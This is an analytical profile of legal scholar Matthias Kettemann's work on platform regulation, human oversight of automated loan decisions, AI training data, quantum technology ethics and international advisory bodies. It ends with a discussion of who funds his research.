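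HIIG's DSA research network, one of Kettemann's current projects, supports the law's implementation through joint research. Germany's states, which also legislate on media, are planning to reform their rules on media and on protecting minors. In a 2026 HBI opinion, Schulz, Dreyer, Jasmin Hamid Habib, Kettemann and Mast commented on these plans, which form the second part of a "State Treaty on Digital Media".

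### Is the DSA censorship?

Critics, many of them American, call the DSA a censorship law. The better argument for this concerns systemic risks, because lawful speech can also be a risk to elections or public debate. It doesn't require showing that officials order platforms to delete particular opinions. The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to six percent of their worldwide turnover, so a cautious company would tighten its rules before anyone told it to, perhaps for users outside Europe as well. Since it would be deleting posts under its own terms, nobody would have a government order to challenge in court.

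Kettemann gave a talk called "DSA: Censorship or Not" in June 2025, which HIIG lists by title only. His published view of platform power suggests that his answer is "not". Kettemann and Schulz regard private speech rules as legitimate in principle, but hold that states keep the main responsibility for human rights online. They think it makes "eminent sense" for state law and private rules to work together, since a few companies now run the spaces where people discuss politics. On this view, censorship would continue without the DSA, because platforms would still remove lawful posts and users would have fewer ways to object. The DSA also requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when they apply their terms. Kettemann spoke about this provision in Amsterdam while the law was still a draft, according to his list of talks (*Vortragsverzeichnis*).

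This is a good answer for individual deletions, where the user gets reasons and can appeal, but a weaker one for changes to the rules. If a platform widens its definition of disinformation because it fears a fine, the user will learn which rule they broke but not why the platform changed it. To find out how often that happens, someone would have to sit in on the meetings where employees discuss new rules, as Kettemann did at Facebook before the DSA existed.

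### Who decides on a loan?

Lawmakers often try to limit the power of automated systems by requiring a human in the loop, a person who takes part in the decision or can correct it. The EU's data protection law, for instance, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A company could try to get around this by having an employee approve every automated recommendation. In a case about Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

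In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied what allows such a person to make a real difference in decisions on consumer loans of up to about one million euros in Germany. After some initial reading, they held a roundtable with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 experts in 13 conversations. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the others included debt advisers, researchers, and staff of Schufa and the financial regulator. The team assigned 694 codes to the transcripts and drew up a model of everyone and everything involved in a loan decision. They adapted the modelling method from earlier work by co-author Fabian Burmeister.

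A typical loan application goes through a set of fixed rules written on the instructions of the bank's management. The software combines the bank's own data with a credit score, usually from Schufa, and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the result is unclear, and the adviser passes the case to a risk analyst, who can look at other criteria and decide largely independently. The interviewees said these systems did not use machine learning, although some staff who worked with them called them AI.

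One adviser described a loan applicant who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension started, but the software treated him as having no income, so a person had to recognise that the loan was reasonable. At another bank, an employee processed a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave because their situation did not fit the form.

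Züger and colleagues use such cases to extend a list of nine roles for humans in the loop that Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price published in 2023. They add a "special case handling role" for people who notice that a case lies outside what the system can deal with and have the authority to treat it differently. They also widen the "resilience role", which originally meant taking over when a system fails, to include the risk analyst, who takes over when the system works properly but reaches no clear result.

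The two roles protect against different mistakes. The yellow light helps only if the software classifies a case as unclear. It would have clearly rejected the man with the severance payment, so he needed an adviser with the time and permission to disagree. A bank that kept the yellow light but didn't let its advisers make exceptions would still turn him away.

The team found seven factors that affect the people and seven that affect the technology. Pay affects the people, for example, because an employee whose bonus depends on the total amount lent will probably take more risks than one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts. Employees are also less likely to overrule the computer if a single wrong decision can get them into serious trouble, or if they overestimate what the software can do. Important technical factors include whether the form has room for unusual circumstances and whether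 the bank records and corrects the system's mistakes.

The team therefore recommends that both employees and applicants understand the whole decision process, that systems pass unclear cases to a person, and that employees be able to bypass the system when it does not fit the case. The team also warns that, as banks automate more, applicants may be the only people entering information, with nobody to help them if the form does not suit their lives.

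Human judgement doesn't always help the applicant. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a customer because the bank had once lost money on another borrower in the same industry. Züger and colleagues accept that people can be more biased than software, and they did not compare human decisions with fully automated ones. They had no data on which loans were repaid or which applicants the banks wrongly rejected. More than half of the interviewees worked for lenders, and people tend to value their own expertise. The study therefore gives a convincing account of what a human in the loop needs, but it can't establish how often human involvement improves decisions. The results may also change if banks move from fixed rules to machine learning, which makes it harder for employees to see why the system recommends a rejection.

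Kettemann is the sixth of seven authors, and Theresa Züger is the first. Four of the seven, but not Kettemann or Schulz, also wrote *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a German report on the same case for the financial sector. This suggests that Züger, Philipp Mahlow, Daniel Pothmann and Katharina Mosene did most of the detailed work, while Schulz led the wider project, which Stiftung Mercator funded. Mosene had been working with Kettemann since at least 2019, when they wrote about hate speech and human rights.

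The credit study is the first of four planned cases, and the team named content moderation as a possible later one. According to HIIG, Kettemann, Mosene, Mahlow, Pothmann and two colleagues presented work on a code of conduct for partly automated moderation in Amsterdam in February 2026. Moderation would be a harder case because a large platform must handle millions of posts a day, while a risk analyst can spend an afternoon on one loan.

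## The Innsbruck professorship and advice to governments and international bodies

Kettemann stood in for other professors for about two years before he got his own chair. On 1 September 2021 he became professor of innovation, theory and philosophy of law in Innsbruck. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research (2021) announced that he would keep his post in Hamburg. His chair belongs to the Department of Legal Theory and Future of Law, which he heads. In his first semester he offered courses in legal philosophy, legal theory, methodology, innovation law and internet law.

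These subjects are related. Often no statute or judgment covers a new technology, so lawyers have to argue from general principles, which legal philosophy examines. The University of Innsbruck also lists "future justice" among his research interests, along with assessing the effects of technologies and technical standards.

Kettemann leads two labs in Innsbruck, the Digital Diversity Law Lab and the Quantum Ethics Lab. The European Forum Alpbach, a yearly conference in Tyrol, lists both in its speaker profile, *Matthias C. Kettemann*.

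### Diversity in training data

In 2024 Kettemann, Felicitas Rachinger and Caroline Voithofer published an article on diversity in AI training data. Most current AI systems learn patterns from large collections of examples, and they tend to work worse for people who rarely appear in those examples. If a public office in Innsbruck uses speech recognition trained mostly on speakers of standard German, the software will probably make more errors with a farmer from a Tyrolean valley than with a caller from Hanover. The developer could improve it by adding recordings from Tyrol.

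More data will not always help. If the same office trained a system on its past decisions about housing benefit, and its clerks had turned down foreign applicants too often, a thousand more files would contain the same pattern. Someone would have to decide which of the old decisions were wrong.

The EU's AI Act partly addresses both problems. It will require providers of high-risk systems, including some that decide on public benefits, to use sufficiently representative data and check it for bias. But to find out whether a system treats an ethnic minority worse, a developer may need to record who belongs to that minority. Data protection law normally restricts this, but the Act allows it as an exception under strict conditions.

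The following year, Kettemann took a broader position on AI as a co-author of *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* (Mansell, Durach et al., 2025). It reviews research on news media, AI and data governance for the Observatory on Information and Democracy, which summarises research for governments and others. Mansell, Durach and colleagues conclude that biased data inevitably lead to biased outputs. They therefore call for more diverse data, transparency, regular audits and a person involved in how organisations use the outputs. "Inevitably" seems too strong if it means that developers can do nothing about bias, since Mansell, Durach and colleagues also ask them to reduce it as far as possible. The claim is more convincing for cases like the housing benefit files. The summary in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* includes the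 finding that adjusting algorithms cannot remove systemic inequalities.

The review also criticizes automated content moderation. Mansell and colleagues found little accountability and weak evidence on how companies train and use these tools. They want researchers to test the tools on real-world data, which companies rarely share. Kettemann had faced a similar restriction in his own study of Facebook.

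The review is more cautious about elections and polarisation than its title suggests. Some studies found no direct effect of disinformation on voting or polarisation, while others found that people more readily believe stories that favour their own candidate. Some also found smaller echo chambers than participants in policy debates assume. Much of this research covers short periods, a few platforms and mainly the Global North. AI makes false information easier to produce and target, but that alone does not show how many people change their vote because of it.

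It is hard to say how much of this comes from Kettemann. A steering committee set the questions, and three panels of volunteers collected and assessed the literature. Hendrix (2025), in *Assessing the Relationship Between Information Ecosystems and Democracy's Woes*, counts more than 60 volunteers and six rapporteurs under the scientific director, Robin Mansell. The Observatory on Information and Democracy's *Governance* page lists Kettemann as AI rapporteur on a panel of 20, alongside the lead rapporteur, Rob Procter. Kettemann is one of seven authors who share credit for the chapter on AI, *Artificial Intelligence, Information Ecosystems and Democracy* (2025), so we can't attribute its conclusions to him alone.

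The review contains 1,664 citations. Nordicom, a Gothenburg publisher, also published it as a book in 2025. Mansell and colleagues write that they make no specific recommendations, but they also write that platforms should have to disclose revenue and traffic so that others can work out what news is worth to the platforms.

### How a recommendation comes about

A rapporteur in an expert group usually writes the drafts, collects the other members' comments and looks for wording the group can accept. The role carries much influence over structure and language, but not the final say. Kettemann has done several other kinds of advisory work, which work differently.

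The Internet Rights and Principles Coalition formed around the Internet Governance Forum to spell out what existing human rights mean online. Nobody appointed its members, and its main text is a non-binding charter. Kettemann had worked on the same idea early on. His list of talks includes a 2008 presentation in Hyderabad, with Wolfgang Benedek and Max Senges, of a "roadmap" towards a human rights architecture for the internet.

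Kettemann sat on the executive committee for NETmundial, the 2014 meeting in São Paulo. Organisers turned written contributions from many countries into a draft, which the participants revised on site. Most participants supported the final statement, but Russia and a few other governments objected. Kettemann's habilitation thesis builds on that statement, so the objections matter for his argument.

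The Council of Europe has a more formal procedure, in which its Committee of Ministers, representing the member states' governments, can set up an expert committee and tell it what to produce. One such committee, which worked in 2016 and 2017, dealt with internet intermediaries, meaning companies that carry, host or find other people's content, such as access providers, search engines and social networks. Its members were government representatives and independent experts. Wolfgang Schulz chaired it, and Kettemann was a rapporteur. The draft went to a steering committee of government officials and then to the Committee of Ministers, which adopted it as a recommendation on 7 March 2018.

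Under the recommendation, a ministry that wants a platform to take down a video that embarrasses the minister should first get an order from a court or another independent authority whose decisions a court can review. There are exceptions, for example for child sexual abuse material. The recommendation also covers companies, which should publish clear rules, restrict content no more than necessary and give users an effective way to complain.

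The recommendation is soft law, so the person who posted the video cannot sue the ministry for ignoring it. Their lawyer can still cite it, and the European Court of Human Rights sometimes refers to such texts when it interprets the Convention. The recommendation also includes some measures for platforms that the EU's Digital Services Act later made compulsory, such as complaint procedures. This overlap doesn't show that the recommendation caused the EU law, because civil society groups and courts were asking for similar things.

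Kettemann can fairly claim a share in the drafting, but the governments decided to adopt the text, and its ideas are not his alone. The recommendation divides the work between states, which must protect human rights, and companies, which should respect them. This division comes from principles on business and human rights that the United Nations endorsed in 2011, though it sounds much like Kettemann and Schulz's own writing. Finding out what he personally changed would require comparing the successive drafts with the other members' comments.

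### Indicators, AI groups and parliament

UNESCO's Internet Universality Indicators are a list of questions for assessing the state of the internet in a country. They cover rights, openness, access and multistakeholder participation, plus themes such as gender and children. Countries take part voluntarily. Researchers carry out the assessment, describing problems and suggesting remedies, and the government decides whether to act on them. Kettemann worked on the assessment of Germany and presented it widely between 2020 and 2022, including to a committee of the German Commission for UNESCO in May 2021 and at a European internet governance meeting in Trieste in June 2022.

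The University of Innsbruck also lists Kettemann, without dates, as a rapporteur for working and expert groups on AI and platform governance at the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). In February 2021 he spoke about media freedom and internet freedom at an OSCE meeting in Vienna. He has also been an expert for the African Union Commission, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, and the research network of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

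In Germany, he has advised the committees of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on legal affairs and consumer protection, on human rights and humanitarian aid, and on the digital agenda. When a Bundestag committee holds a public hearing, the parliamentary groups choose the experts, who usually submit a written statement and then answer questions. Since the groups tend to pick people whose views they find useful, an invitation is weak evidence that other lawyers agree with the expert.

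The expert signs the statement alone, so credit is easier to assign here than in an expert group. The statement's effect is much harder to trace, because the committee can ignore it or may have planned the same change anyway.

Kettemann seems to advise groups from more than one party. His list of talks includes one in 2014 to a discussion group run by the Social Democrats' parliamentary group and the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to that party. In March 2020 he spoke about human rights online to a working group of the Christian Democrats' parliamentary group, and that December he spoke about fundamental rights on TikTok to the national board of the Young Liberals.

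He also has at least an indirect say in research policy. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Matthias C. Kettemann* (2024) describes him as "AI theme sponsor" for a German research ministry's funding guideline on assessing the effects of innovation. Ministries often give this kind of title to an expert who looks after one subject area within a programme.

### Rules for quantum technologies

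In September 2022 Kettemann and Meryem Vural gave a talk in Munich called "Q Day Law", with a subtitle about protecting future freedoms "today". Much of the encryption that protects online banking and private messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. Specialists use "Q-Day" to mean the day when a quantum computer is large enough to solve some of them.

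An intelligence service could record a journalist's encrypted messages now, store them and read them once it has a quantum computer powerful enough to decrypt them. If a state has a duty to protect the journalist's sources, it would therefore have to get companies and public bodies, well before Q-Day, to switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

Kettemann also co-wrote *Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies* (Schmidt, Artaud and colleagues, 2026), a wider paper on quantum computers, sensors and communication that first appeared as a preprint in 2025. Schmidt and colleagues speak for a community that grew out of a workshop series in Karlsruhe. They start from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in the 1980s. A society can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but little is known about its effects then, and by the time they are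 clear, the technology is hard to change. They conclude that research on social effects should develop together with the technology and in close contact with the engineers.

Schmidt and colleagues worry in particular about a "quantum divide" between countries and groups that have access to the technology and those that don't. A physics student in Nairobi may find free learning materials online but have no machine to work on and no employer nearby. They therefore call for scholarships, fairer research partnerships and more attention to uses in health and the environment. They also warn that priorities tied to the military or high finance may keep people out and reinforce existing inequalities.

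Schmidt and colleagues propose a fairly modest role for law. They think anticipatory governance, in which authorities watch a technology and adapt as they learn, appears more efficient than regulating it early. They want governments to extend existing environmental rules to quantum technologies, and researchers to study whether technical standards will bring countries together or divide them. They also mention treaties against turning the technologies into weapons, but only as a distant goal, because many civilian and military uses rely on the same equipment.

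This approach avoids rules that would soon be out of date. But someone has to decide when watching is no longer enough, and the paper doesn't settle who. As Collingridge's argument implies, a company that has already sold a product to hospitals and banks will resist a new duty more strongly than one with a prototype.

The paper is also imprecise about encryption. Schmidt and colleagues write that quantum key distribution, which uses the laws of physics to exchange secret keys, could make medical and financial data safer, and that "the same capability" could make existing security systems obsolete. But the threat to existing encryption comes from quantum computers, not key distribution. Lawmakers need to distinguish the two because the threat from quantum computers requires replacing old encryption everywhere, while key distribution requires deciding whether to buy new equipment.

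The organisers had emailed all 138 past workshop participants, and 25 people, including Kettemann, became authors. They live in 12 countries, but workshop participation leans towards Europe. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this, call the paper a snapshot, and warn that an author may not agree with everything in it. Three people wrote the first draft, and nine combined the contributions on each topic. Kettemann was in neither group. Like all the authors, he provided input, reviewed the text and approved the final version, so the paper is evidence of positions he can broadly support, but not of his own detailed argument.

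### The UNESCO commission

Kettemann has a more prominent role in UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), which has advised the organisation since 1998. *Matthias C. Kettemann in World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, 2024) announced on 19 July 2024 that UNESCO had appointed him as one of 18 members. The Austrian foreign ministry nominated him. Members serve four years, so his term should end in about 2028. He is also the commission's rapporteur for quantum computing.

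COMEST set up a working group on the subject in September 2023, ten months before HBI announced his appointment. The group held a private hearing with experts in May 2024 and presented a concept note in Paris that September. In a guest post for *Der Standard*, *Wie die Unesco ethische Standards für die Zukunft der Quantentechnologie setzt* (2024), Kettemann explained the project and discussed the need for ethical principles in quantum computing. Outside specialists sent written comments on the group's text in February 2025. The commission revised the report and adopted it on 17 September 2025.

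HIIG lists Kettemann as the only author of the *Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology* (2025). This overstates his part. According to the abstract on the same page, a working group drafted the text and the whole commission (COMEST) revised it. As rapporteur he probably wrote or edited a good deal of the report, but its judgments are COMEST's and don't necessarily represent the views of UNESCO's member states.

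Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, commented on a 70-page UNESCO report on quantum computing ethics, apparently this one. He was glad that UNESCO had started early but thought that, in broad strokes, the report could have been about "the ethics of anything". He thought it was mainly useful for explaining the basic physics and correcting misconceptions.

His objection is serious, since fairness, transparency and sustainability apply to almost every technology. Schmidt and colleagues answer it in their paper by accepting that most of their concerns are familiar and looking at how quantum technologies change them, for instance by making access depend on rare and expensive equipment. General principles can also give a small country's officials a starting point. But a health minister deciding which patient records to re-encrypt first needs to know how long the records must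 stay secret and how soon a machine might break the old encryption. The minister can't work out either of these from a principle such as solidarity.

### Who pays for the research

The University of Innsbruck publishes a partial list of the bodies that have funded Kettemann's research. It includes the Austrian Science Fund, Germany's foreign and economics ministries, the Council of Europe and the German Commission for UNESCO. The foundations include Mercator and Volkswagen, as well as the Friedrich Ebert and Friedrich Naumann foundations, which are close to the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP respectively. The companies listed are Google, Deutsche Telekom and the science and technology company Merck KGaA. The university also says he has consulted for foundations, ministries and companies in the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed firms, but does not name these clients.

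Google runs a search engine and a video platform, and Deutsche Telekom sells internet access, so both are intermediaries with a direct interest in the rules that Kettemann helps to write. A company can influence research without dictating results, by choosing which studies to fund. It might pay for a study of how platforms could regulate themselves but not for one on how to break them up, and the funded study may still be entirely honest. Governments can do the same. A foreign ministry that funds research on internet governance also negotiates about it, and the Council of Europe is both one of Kettemann's funders and one of the bodies he has advised.

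Mansell, Kettemann and their colleagues call it "essential" to monitor researchers' independence and the effects of corporate and government funding. It is reasonable to apply this standard to his own work. Naming the funders is a useful safeguard. Their variety is another, because he would find it difficult to please them all at once; they include Reset.tech, which campaigns for stricter platform rules. The recommendation on intermediaries also had to get past government officials and other experts, which limits what any funder could achieve through one rapporteur.

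But the list gives no amounts, dates or projects, so a reader can't tell whether Google paid for a conference or several years of research, or whether it paid before, during or after a mandate that concerned the company. A table with one line for each grant would show most of this. A similar table for consulting would be even more useful, because consulting fees usually go to the adviser personally and research grants to the university.

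Some of the ties are between colleagues and involve no money. Schulz, who chaired the intermediaries committee, also works with Kettemann at HBI and HIIG. Jeanette Hofmann, a director of HIIG, sits on the steering committee that oversaw the 2025 review, and HIIG hosted its Berlin launch in January 2025. Internet law is a small field, so some overlap is hard to avoid, but praise or a new mandate from within this circle is weaker evidence of the quality of his work than the same from outside it.
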